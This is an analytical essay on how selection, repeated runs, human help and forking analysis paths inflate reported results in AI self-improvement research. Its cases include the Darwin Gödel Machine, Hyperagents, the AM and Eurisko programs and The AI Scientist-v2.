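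Two later systems also allow this comparison. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) presents SIFT, a cheaper search based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Both searches used 50 Polyglot tasks, and the agents they produced were then tested on all 225. The figures for hyperagents are medians of five runs.

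| Search | Starting agent, 50 → 225 tasks | Chosen agent, 50 → 225 tasks | Gain, 50 → 225 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.0% → 14.2% | 38.0% → 30.7% | 24.0 → 16.5 points |
| SIFT, with the model Qwen3-30B | 16% → 20.0% | 38% → 31.1% | 22 → 11 points |
| Hyperagents | 14.0% → 8.4% | 34.0% → 26.7% | 20.0 → 18.3 points |

The chosen agents all scored about 7 points lower on the full set than on the search tasks. For hyperagents, the starting agent also lost almost 6 points, so harder tasks could explain most of the drop. For SIFT, the starting agent scored higher on the full set, and half of the measured gain disappeared. The three searches appear to have used the same 50 tasks, so they are not three independent tests. They suggest that a gain measured on the search tasks is usually too large, by an amount that varies a lot.

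Rescoring the winner several times on the same 50 tasks would help separate the causes. If its average fell well below 38 per cent, the original score was lucky. If it stayed at 38 per cent, the agent was better at those tasks than at the rest, either because its edits had adapted to them or because the tasks suited it from the start.

### New models and new benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model inside the agent that had scored highest on SWE-bench in their search. With o3-mini, the starting agent solved 23.0 per cent of the 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 33.0 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 19.0 and 59.5 per cent. Each run required new attempts, which rules out a lucky score as the main explanation for the improvement, but the evolved agent could still have adapted to the tasks, because the 200 tasks were the same.

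A stronger test is to run an agent on a benchmark that its search did not use. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, against 14.2 per cent for the starting agent, a gain of almost 15 points, or nearly four standard errors. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained about as much on Polyglot tasks outside its search. A real improvement of about 15 points on Polyglot therefore seems well supported.

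The evidence that improvements transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench is weak. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. With 200 tasks, that 4.5-point difference is about one standard error.

The Polyglot agent also scored only slightly higher than the starting agent when both used other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3 per cent on the full benchmark, compared with 32.0 for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8 and 35.6. Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the improvements carry over to other models, but each gain amounts to about three tasks out of 225. The search may mainly have fixed problems that o3-mini, but not the Claude models, had with the original tools.

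A large gain on the search benchmark can also fail to transfer at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, ran a competing search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on about 60 Polyglot tasks. The winning agent scored 77.9 per cent, up from 50.8 for the starting agent. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, it scored 13.3 per cent, compared with 16.7 for the starting agent. If that subset also had 60 tasks, the difference was only two tasks, so the search probably did no harm, but it produced no measured gain there either.

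The agent found by Liu and colleagues' own method did transfer, with its score on SWE-bench Pro rising from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent. They had a stake in the outcome of this comparison, and they acknowledge that they made few independent runs and used fixed subsets of tasks.

### Why the best scores of repeated searches agree

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot. The best agents averaged 40.7 per cent on the 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Only scores of 38, 42 and 42 per cent fit these figures. If the main run was one of the three, the team presented its lowest-scoring Polyglot run. They report no repeats on SWE-bench, where the headline figure of 50.0 per cent comes from a single run.

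They take the small standard deviation as evidence that the search gives consistent results. However, the best of many noisy scores varies much less than a single score. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 14 per cent and attempted 50 tasks, the best score would average about 26 per cent. It would have a standard deviation of only about 2 points across repeated searches, so a search that produced no improvement would also look consistent.

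The average of 40.7 per cent is far above 26, so the search achieved something. But the close agreement is only weak evidence that the three chosen agents are equally good. To find out, the team would have to test each agent on tasks that the search did not use.

Fu and colleagues come closer to this by running SIFT four times with o3-mini and testing each chosen agent on the full benchmark. The agent from the main run scored 35.1 per cent, and those from the three repeats scored between 32.0 and 35.6. All four beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7 per cent, but that figure comes from one run, and SIFT used a different model to write the edits. The original model was no longer available, so Fu and colleagues could not repeat the older search exactly.

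### Five runs and held-out tests for hyperagents

*Hyperagents* avoids several of these problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran every method five times and measured the chosen agents on test tasks that the search never used. They tested the system on coding, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, designing rewards for training simulated robots, and grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. A hyperagent can edit the part of its code that determines how it looks for improvements, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine people wrote those instructions for o1 and the agent cannot change them.

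On paper review, the median test score rose from 0 to 71.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 59.0 to 75.0. The researchers point out that the starting score is misleading, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Guessing at random between accept and reject would score about 50 per cent. It is therefore more informative to compare the result with an existing reviewing agent, which scored 63.0 per cent. The median is 8 points higher than that, but the lower end of the interval is 4 points below it.

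The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing five runs at random from the original five many times, with repeats allowed, and taking the median of each draw. With only five runs, the lowest run is the median in about 6 per cent of draws, and so is the highest. A standard 95 per cent interval cuts off only 2.5 per cent at each end, so it covers the full range of the five runs, from worst to best.

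The significance tests have a similar limitation. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. With five pairs, the two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. Their reported values below 0.05 must come from the less strict one-sided test or from pairing the results differently.

Hyperagents did better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine on both paper review and robot rewards. After the researchers rewrote the older system's instructions by hand for each type of task, its median scores were 59.0 per cent on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, against 71.0 per cent and 0.372 for hyperagents. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results support at most the claim that hyperagents can do without this manual work, and do not establish that they outperform a system people have adapted to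 the task.

To test whether the system had become better at improving agents, the researchers used a measure called improvement@k. A fixed editor produces up to k new agents, the researchers pick the best one on a validation set, and the measure is how much that agent outscores the starting agent on a test set. The result therefore includes the number of attempts, and the data used to choose the agent is separate from the data used to score it. Editors taken from earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards achieved a median gain of 63.0 points on olympiad grading within 50 attempts, compared with zero for the original editor.

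Part of this gain again came from learning the answer format. The advantage also mostly disappeared in longer searches that allowed the editor to change. After 200 iterations, searches that began with an experienced hyperagent reached 64.0 per cent and those that began from scratch reached 61.0 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Experience helped searches improve faster at first, but there is little evidence that it raised the final result.

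Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that they kept the tasks, language models and scoring rules fixed, as well as the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. They say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The five runs and separate test tasks support their narrower claim that the system improves agents and that some of what it learns is useful on other tasks.

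### Simple sampling with the same budget

All these searches produce many programs and keep the best, so it is unclear how much their more complicated parts add. Gideoni and colleagues compared three published search systems with two much simpler methods. One of these, random sampling, uses a language model to generate many programs independently and keeps the best. It has no improvement loop, so its advantage over a typical program comes entirely from selection.

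In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then writes another batch after seeing a few that ran successfully. In the mathematics experiments, each batch had 20 programs, and the model saw three of them, picked at random. The method favours high-scoring programs only in the final choice.

The published systems were ShinkaEvolve, which evolves programs for many types of problem; ADAS, which designs agents; and AIDE, built for machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. All methods had the same budget in the comparisons below. The last two columns show how the simple methods did against the published system.

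| Problems | Limit per problem | Published system | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 2 wins, 2 ties, 5 losses | 4 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 wins, 2 losses | 8 wins, 2 losses |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours on one graphics processor | AIDE | 2 wins, 8 losses | 6 wins, 4 losses |

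Gideoni and colleagues report that in every setting, at least one of their baselines matched or beat the published system. This gives the simple methods two chances to succeed in each setting. Random sampling did clearly worse than AIDE, and somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve on the mathematical bounds. Sequential sampling is stronger evidence for simple methods, because it performed comparably to the published system in all three comparisons without ever selecting good programs to build on.

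On the Kaggle competitions, the programs produced by the simple methods almost never ran without errors at first, so the researchers added a step in which the model repeatedly debugged each one. This suggests that feedback from errors can matter a lot even when the more elaborate parts of a search do not.

The main weakness is that the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because a full comparison cost over $70 per problem. They could estimate the role of luck only for the simple methods, which had produced more programs to resample. They adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its results, and one of its creators helped with the runs, so careless setup is unlikely to explain the outcome. The budgets were also small. Larger ones might favour a more elaborate search, although Gideoni and colleagues cite later work on theorem proving in which a very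 simple search remained competitive at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

### Hints from experts

Gideoni and colleagues also tested how much a search depends on the expert knowledge in its initial prompt. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes the best known result, suggests putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve reached its published bound in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained minimal expert knowledge.

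Three runs with each prompt are too few to be sure that the expert prompt works better. If the prompts were equally good, four successes in six runs would still split three to one in favour of the expert prompt one time in five. But the comparison does show that a single run with the minimal prompt could have made ShinkaEvolve look either excellent or disappointing.

The expert prompt did not help the simple methods. Random sampling reached 2.626 with it and 2.632 without it, and sequential sampling reached 2.621 with it and 2.636 without it. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints after seeing which mistakes their system made. If so, people had already used the results of earlier runs to improve later ones, and the cost of the published run does not include that work.

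The way people formulate a problem can matter even more than the hints. One of the nine problems asks for the lowest possible upper bound on a constant in Fourier analysis. Searches with the usual formula had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rescaled the formula and allowed it eight terms instead of four, and both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The bound fell about 20 times as far after this human change as it had in the earlier searches.

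Anyone can check these bounds exactly, so the risk here is misplaced credit, not selection inflation.

### Choosing among noisy designs

The agent-design experiments described earlier, whose scores dropped between validation and test, have both problems. Each search method designed procedures for answering questions from the AIME mathematics competition with up to ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model. The searches tested each design three times on the 30 questions from 2024. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winning designs on the 2025 questions. Random sampling evaluated 50 designs, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and ADAS up to 90.

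When the researchers tested each method's winning design three times, random sampling seemed to have found the best one. Its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared when they tested the winners ten times. A randomly chosen test run of ShinkaEvolve's winner had a 0.49 probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen run of random sampling's winner.

The researchers calculate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 passes through the questions, which implies a standard deviation of at least 3.9 points for one pass and 2.2 for three. If 50 designs were equally good, luck would therefore make the highest score about 5 points too high after three passes. This is close to the observed difference on the test questions, where the search winners' scores fell at least 5 points more than the score of a simple majority vote.

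The majority vote takes the model's most common answer after it is asked the same question five or ten times. It involves no search, yet it beat every design the searches had chosen based on three passes. Testing every design more often would have been expensive, since each evaluation cost between $1 and $10.

Gideoni and colleagues propose reducing this testing with an evaluation cascade, which tests every design a few times and then retests only the most promising ones. Suppose 50 designs get three passes each, and the top ten get ten more. This takes 250 passes, half as many as testing all 50 designs ten times. A finalist's average over its ten new passes has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Even if the ten finalists were equally good, choosing by the new scores alone would therefore overstate the winner's score by only about 2 points.

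The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged scoring is also a cascade. It adds new tasks at each stage but keeps the old scores in the total, so luck in the early stages still affects the result. The cascade for the AIME designs repeats the same questions, which reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but cannot show whether a design works well only on those questions. A team can avoid both problems by testing the finalists on new tasks and choosing among them by those scores alone.

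A cheap first stage can compare agents without using task scores. In SIFT, a language model reads the code of two agents and judges which is better. Ten such comparisons cost about $0.44, while scoring an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. The model has no access to the agents' results, so its judgements cannot favour agents that were lucky on the tasks. But SIFT combines these judgements with the 50-task scores, so luck can still affect which agents it selects.

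Gideoni and colleagues also recommend comparing the finalists by probability of improvement, the chance that one run of design A scores higher than one run of design B, with a tie counting as half. They extend this to the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a design beats a single run of every alternative. To estimate it, a program repeatedly draws one recorded score for each design and counts how often each design scores highest, dividing ties among the leaders.

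They illustrate the idea with two designs. One always scores 20 per cent, while the other scores 12 per cent nine times out of ten and 100 per cent the remaining time. The erratic design has the higher average, at 20.8 per cent, so a team that picked by average score would choose it. The steady design wins nine comparisons out of ten, so a team that picked by probability of dominance would choose that one instead.

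The better choice depends on how someone will use the design. A user who runs it once and needs a dependable answer may prefer the steady one, while someone who runs it thousands of times and cares about the total number of correct answers should prefer the higher average. The probability of dominance also depends on which other designs are in the comparison, since adding good ones lowers every other design's chance of coming first.

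With a cascade and this measure, random sampling found a design that beat every other design chosen by a search. Better scoring had made up for the earlier disadvantage, but the design still did only about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, a rule that a person could write in a few lines.

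## Choosing which papers, proofs and discoveries to show

Some self-improvement loops produce a paper, a proof or a new concept instead of a score. If such a loop attempts 1,000 proofs and one passes a reliable check, the theorem is just as true as if the loop had made only one attempt. A second check would give the same answer, so there is no selection inflation. But a reader who sees only that proof cannot tell how often the loop succeeds, what resources the failures used or how much work a person did to find the valid proof.

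### What a check can settle

Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, and the attempts are independent. The loop needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so the average cost of a proof is c/p. At a success rate of 1 per cent and $5 per attempt, that is $500, although only $5 appears in the log of the successful attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, which at the same success rate is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 95 per cent for 300. A laboratory that can pay for 300 attempts will usually have a proof to show, even though a user who tries once has only a 1 per cent chance of getting one.

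A team can choose which problems to report as well as which attempts. If it tries 60 problems and solves three, a paper about only those three can be accurate yet omit the 5 per cent success rate. Readers need to know how many problems the team tried and how many attempts it made, because extra attempts only help with problems that the loop can sometimes solve.

All this assumes that the check is reliable. Suppose it passes every correct proof but also passes a share e of the wrong ones. Among the proofs that pass, the share that is correct is

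p / (p + (1−p)e).

| Share of attempts that are correct | Check passes 10% of wrong proofs | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |

A referee who catches 99 wrong proofs in 100 is a good safeguard when half of all submissions are correct. But if the same referee reads the output of a loop that fails 99 times in 100, about half of the proofs that pass will be wrong. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, but it rises as the success rate falls, and success rates are lowest on the hardest problems. Proof-checking software, which verifies every logical step, lets through far fewer errors, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

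Reviewers of an experimental paper provide a much weaker check. They judge whether the work is clear, plausible and interesting, usually without repeating the experiments, and another group of reviewers might disagree with them. Their verdict therefore depends partly on luck, as a test score does, and picking the paper with the best reviews makes it look better than it is.

Even when a perfect check is available, people still have to decide which results matter, because a program can produce any number of true statements that nobody wants. This was already an issue in the 1970s with AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics.

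### AM's best run

Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and deletion. It had about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding and judging new concepts. AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots for examples, definitions, generalisations and the like. Most slots were empty at first, and all the program did was fill them.

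AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons in its favour, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons. If the results looked interesting, it created a new concept whose empty slots suggested further tasks. It then applied the same heuristics to the concepts it had added.

One of AM's heuristics was to look at the items for which a function gives an extreme value. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, it picks out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are essentially the primes. AM reached the concept of number less directly. It found so few examples of equal sets that it loosened the definition of equality, and one of the looser versions was "has the same length as".

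By the end of a run, AM had about 300 concepts. Lenat estimates that 25 of the new ones (about one in seven) were "winners", 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. He could recognise the winners partly because mathematicians had already found them useful, and he notes that people can judge what is worthwhile only in hindsight. Elsewhere, he counts two moments of insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

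A run of AM took about one hour of computing time, and the whole project used about 500 hours. Much of that time went into debugging and experiments, so the number of complete runs was probably well below 500. Lenat's thesis presents what he calls AM's "best run", which took only about 0.2 per cent of the project's computing time.

The few discoveries that Lenat considered AM's very best came from runs that had gone in different directions from the best run. The printed list of tasks for the best run leaves out some of the duller ones. Lenat disclosed both facts, so readers could know that they were looking at a good run, slightly tidied, but they could not tell what an ordinary run would have looked like.

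### Help with the discoveries

According to Lenat, AM received no help from the user during its best run, and all the discoveries in the thesis came from unguided runs. He estimates that a user who steered the program could have made it two or three times as fast, mainly by pushing it towards results the user already knew.

The record of the run includes some smaller contributions from the user. AM's method for finding square roots was very slow, so it prompted the user for a better one. It did the same for finding all the ways to factor a number and for listing a number's divisors. None of these methods determined what AM investigated next. But AM received the faster method for divisors before it sorted numbers by how many divisors they have, which is how it arrived at the primes in this run. It had already found many examples with the slow method, so it might well have reached the primes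 anyway, only later.

The user also named the results. AM found that each number it tried could be written as a product of primes in exactly one way, and the user renamed this observation "the unique factorization theorem". It found that each even number it tried was a sum of primes in at least one way, and the user renamed this "Goldbach's conjecture", after a famous unsolved problem about sums of two primes. The same run produced observations that nobody named after a theorem, such as that each number is the sum of one number, itself. Readers see the first two as discoveries and the third as trivial because of centuries of mathematics outside the program.

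AM was not designed to prove anything, so it could not separate true patterns from accidental ones. In the best run, it merged two concepts because whenever a product was a perfect square, the numbers multiplied seemed to be squares too. This pattern is false, since 2 × 8 = 16. Lenat spotted the mistake and noted that it did no harm. AM also proposed unique factorisation, which readers can trust only because mathematicians have proved it.

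Lenat acknowledges that the "very best examples of AM in action" reached their final form only after a person had developed them by hand. In the thesis summary, he writes that AM discovered no mathematics new to humanity purely on its own, though it inspired a couple of small results. In a later chapter, he counts some new mathematics as coming directly from the program but calls the total minuscule.

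### How much AM's own choices mattered

Lenat also changed parts of AM to see how this affected its behaviour. Each concept had a number estimating its worth, which influenced the order of tasks.

| Change to AM | Effect on its major discoveries |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept gets the same initial worth | Mostly the same discoveries, about three times as slowly |
| AM picks at random from its top 20 tasks | About three times as slow |
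| AM keeps every task and picks among all of them at random, with equal initial worths | At least 100 times as slow |
| AM starts without the concept of equality | It never reaches numbers |

Lenat warns that AM was too ad hoc for the numbers to mean much. Still, the third change suggests that the program's own choices, a case of loop selection, contributed a great deal to its results.

The last change shows how much could depend on a decision made before the run. Lenat had chosen the 115 starting concepts, and without one of them AM lost the whole line of work that made it famous. Other discoveries were less fragile. AM derived multiplication in four ways, so it would probably still have found multiplication if one of them had been removed.

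### Eurisko and the Traveller fleet

AM could add concepts but not heuristics, and Lenat came to believe this was why it eventually stopped producing good ideas. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a successor that treated its heuristics as concepts, so it could modify them and invent new ones. Lenat also wanted the program to rewrite the code that controlled it, but its attempts always produced bugs.

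Eurisko's best-known result came from a science-fiction war game called Traveller. In the game's tournament, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, subject to more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts to the program by hand to describe the game and supplied a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program then repeated a cycle:

1. It changed the design of a fleet, for example by altering the number of ships or their armour.
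2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several general rules that would have favoured the winner.
4. It tested these rules against earlier battles and, if several survived, against new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others.
5. It used the surviving rules to guide later changes.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of the other entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous weapon. In the most common kind of battle, Eurisko's fleet destroyed all the enemy's ships in five exchanges of fire and kept almost half its own. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

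These wins are good evidence that the fleets were strong. Each tournament had six knockout rounds, so a fleet no better than its opponents would win a given tournament about once in 64 tries and both about once in 4,000. The tournaments were also a fresh test, because the opponents' fleets had played no part in the search and nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

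Lenat's regular intervention makes it harder to settle how much credit Eurisko deserves for the win. The program ran for about 1,300 hours. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he liked. At that rate, he intervened about 108 times. He divided the credit "about 60/40%" between himself and the program, and added that neither could have won alone.

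Lenat's reasons for giving Eurisko a substantial share of the credit are plausible. He reports that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. The game's designers had made a mathematical model that favoured about 20 huge ships, and Lenat's own starting fleet was similar, so people initially favoured a different kind of fleet from Eurisko's. The program also found odd details in the rules that a person might have missed. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. After the first hit, 100 remained and the ship fought on at full strength, which anyone can check against the rulebook.

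The reasons for giving Lenat the larger share are just as clear. He recognised the value of some designs when the program did not, and he removed faulty rules that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time". If he decided whether to keep or discard ten rules at each review, he made more than 1,000 decisions in all, which could have supplied up to about 1,000 bits of information. Someone who picks the best of ten runs five times in a row supplies 16.6 bits.

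Neither argument supports an exact split of the credit. The 60/40 figure was Lenat's own estimate, and measuring his contribution would have required running the same program without his reviews. Those runs might have found a weaker fleet, or the same fleet much later. The wins show that the fleets were good, but they are weak evidence of what Eurisko could have done alone, because the search depended on Lenat's decisions every night.

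### A thousand mathematical concepts

Lenat also gives more complete counts for Eurisko's work in mathematics. The program began with about 200 concepts in set theory and number theory. In about 500 hours, it considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, and a person later confirmed this rating. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and seven useful new types of slot.

These 18 items matter most for self-improvement, because they could change how Eurisko worked afterwards. They made up 1.8 per cent of the concepts it considered, and came at a rate of one for every 28 hours of computing. Lenat was disappointed that none of the heuristics was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. He also improved many of the number-theory concepts by hand after Eurisko found them, for instance by replacing a slow method of factoring with a fast one.

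One of the 11 heuristics was that if the program needs the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute the inverse. Eurisko had learned this from operations such as multiplication, which is quick to do but slow to reverse. A paper that presented only this rule and a few others like it would have made the program look much more productive. Reported alongside the thousand concepts and the 500 hours, the rules show that Eurisko did make useful changes, but rarely.

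### The critique by Ritchie and Hanna

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to criticise how their field reported its work. They argued that researchers often built large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, and they found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

The introduction to the 1990 reprint of their article describes a pattern in which a researcher writes a complex program, gets "one or two impressive printouts" and publishes papers reporting this. More careful researchers also explained how their program worked, but the explanation did not always match the code. When it did not, readers may take an impressive output as support for a theory that had little to do with producing it.

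Even a thousand successful runs of AM would not reveal this kind of misplaced credit, because they would not show which part of the program was responsible. Lenat's thesis names the heuristics as the apparent key to AM's success and lists them one by one. But he concedes in the thesis that they were "often interwoven with each other into large program pieces", so he could not easily record what each one contributed. He later put the number of separate rules in the code at about 150, although the thesis had listed about 240.

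Lenat accepted the general complaint about reporting standards and admitted some sloppiness. He defended his account of AM's control system as accurate but said he had described the rules too briefly. He pointed out that his critics had correctly worked out many of the missing details, which suggested to him that the thesis could not have been too unclear. This is a reasonable defence of the thesis as a description, but it leaves open which parts made AM succeed.

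By then, Lenat's explanation of that success had changed. AM represented mathematical functions as short Lisp programs and created new concepts by making small changes to them. In the Eurisko paper, Lenat argues that these changes often produced meaningful mathematics only because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. When he made similar changes to heuristics, the results were almost always useless and often harmful. Lenat and John Seely Brown returned to the question in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984).

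If this explanation is right, much of AM's high success rate came from the choice of language, and the 25 winners among 185 new concepts are weak evidence of how well the method works on other subjects. Lenat's remedy fits this explanation. He and his colleagues designed a new language for Eurisko in which small changes to a heuristic usually produced another meaningful heuristic, restoring by hand an advantage that AM had by luck.

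The computer scientist Tom Dietterich accepted that AM had behaved in interesting and novel ways but called it "a methodological failure of AI" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, agrees that the program's apparent promise "was not borne out". But Haase gives Lenat more credit for trying to explain and fix its problems, at a time when most AI projects ended after "a handful of examples".

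Haase's judgement seems fairer to Lenat, who had tested altered versions of AM and built Eurisko in response to AM's limits. Dietterich's point still holds for the field. Lenat ran the tests on his own program and judged most of the results himself. The strongest evidence would have come from other people rebuilding AM from the published description and counting the good concepts it found, but an obscure description makes that difficult.

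### Three papers for a workshop

AI systems can now write complete research papers, which raises the same questions about who chose the papers shown and from how many. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) presents a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, makes figures and writes the manuscript. Unlike its predecessor, it does not need people to write a code template for each topic, and it uses tree search to choose which experiments to pursue.

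The team submitted three manuscripts, which it describes as "fully autonomous", to a peer-reviewed workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One did well enough to be accepted, a rate of 33 per cent. With only three submissions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent, so this rate is of very little use for predicting how the next paper would do.

A team that submits three papers is also more likely to get at least one accepted than a team that submits only one. If each paper had a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would be accepted about half the time. With a 10 per cent chance, the figure would be about 27 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with the system usually failing.

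Yamada and colleagues acknowledge in the later journal account that the team filtered the system's outputs by hand, so the three manuscripts were not a random sample of its work. This filtering is consistent with the claim of autonomy if the claim means only that no person wrote or edited the manuscripts, but not if it means that the system also chose, without help, which papers to show.

The acceptance rate per manuscript generated is therefore below 33 per cent if the team left out any finished manuscripts, and it falls further with each one left out. Suppose the system had written 30 manuscripts and the team had picked three, one of which was accepted. The acceptance rate would be 3.3 per cent. At $20 per manuscript, the accepted paper would have cost $600 to produce, and people would also have spent time reading and choosing.

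That yield would not show how many of the 30 papers could have passed review, because reviewers saw only three. If the team had chosen no better than chance, about ten of the 30 would be expected to pass. If it had chosen perfectly, only the accepted paper would be good enough. In the first case, the system would deserve nearly all the credit. In the second, the team would have done selection work that an ordinary user would need to repeat.

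A team could distinguish these cases by submitting a few randomly chosen manuscripts alongside its favourites, without telling reviewers which were which. If both groups did equally well, the filtering added little. Three papers in each group would be far too few to tell, but larger groups would take a lot of reviewers' time. Paid reviewers who had agreed to take part could assess the random papers instead, so that a real workshop would not be filled with work the team did not think worth submitting.

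## Forking paths and multiple comparisons

The teams described so far had several runs, agents or papers and picked one. A team that has one set of results and analyses it only once can also overstate its evidence, if it would have analysed different results differently.

### One analysis out of many possible ones

Researchers usually claim an effect when the p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no effect, is below 5 per cent. The threshold limits false claims to one in 20 only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

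Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four situations:

- Only one test is possible, and the researchers run it.
- Several tests are possible, and the researchers choose one before they see the data.
- The researchers run one test, but other data would have led them to a different one.
- The researchers run many tests and report the best result.

Gelman and Loken doubt that many researchers run test after test in search of a good result, a practice critics call fishing or p-hacking. They think it is more common to run a single test that suits the data. When critics object, these researchers truthfully reply that they ran only one analysis, but they don't claim to have fixed its details in advance.

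One of their examples is a study that linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth, with the strength of the link depending on social class. This pattern was not significant in the American sample when the researchers used the same questionnaire as in the Danish sample. It became significant after they removed two questions they judged unreliable for Americans. Their reason may have been sound, but they might not have looked for unreliable questions if the full questionnaire had given the expected result. A team is in the same position if it removes "broken" tasks from a benchmark after its agent fails them.

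Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value depends on data the researchers could have seen but didn't, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how they would have analysed those data. They therefore consider it fair to criticise researchers for what they would have done with other data, though it may seem unfair.

In a question published in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), the economics student Michael Wiebe suggested that one of Gelman and Loken's examples was ordinary multiple testing. If researchers always pick the most favourable test, running only that one does give as many false positives as running them all. But unlike a team that ran 20 tests and can disclose them all, they have no other tests to disclose.

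### How false positives add up

If there is no real effect, each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Independent tests (k) | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Some of these false positives would be apparent losses, which a team hoping for an improvement would not announce. The team's chance of falsely announcing a gain after k tests is 1 − 0.975ᵏ, or 22 per cent for ten tests and 40 per cent for 20. The Bonferroni and false-discovery corrections adjust for the number of tests, so using them requires knowing how many were run.

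In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated data with no real effect and let an imaginary researcher choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the results, control for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Each of these common choices alone raised the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to between 8 and 13 per cent. All four together raised it to 61 per cent.

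The possible tests usually overlap, so the formula overstates the chance of a false positive. Suppose a self-improvement loop has no effect, and a team compares its final agent with the original on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The team plots the results, then tests the easy tasks, the hard tasks or all of them, whichever shows the strongest evidence of improvement. It could explain a gain in any of the three. Its chance of falsely announcing an improvement is 5.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a test fixed in advance and 7.3 per cent for the best of three independent tests.

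Gelman and Loken note that such choices matter less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 per cent would probably show up under any reasonable analysis, but a gain of two or three points might not.

### The forks in a self-improvement report

A team that compares an improved agent with an older one has at least five decisions to make:

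- Task subset. It can use every task, leave out those with faulty tests, or leave out those the original agent already solved.
- Metric. It can report success at the first attempt, success within three attempts, or cost per success.
- Failed and cheating runs. It can count them as failures, repeat them, or leave them out.
- Baseline. It can compare the agent with its starting version, a competitor's published score, or a competitor it has rerun itself.
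- Date of the comparison. It can use the best systems from when the project began or from when the paper appears.

With three options for each of the first four decisions and two for the last, there are 162 possible analyses. Many would give nearly the same answer, so they are not equivalent to 162 independent tests.

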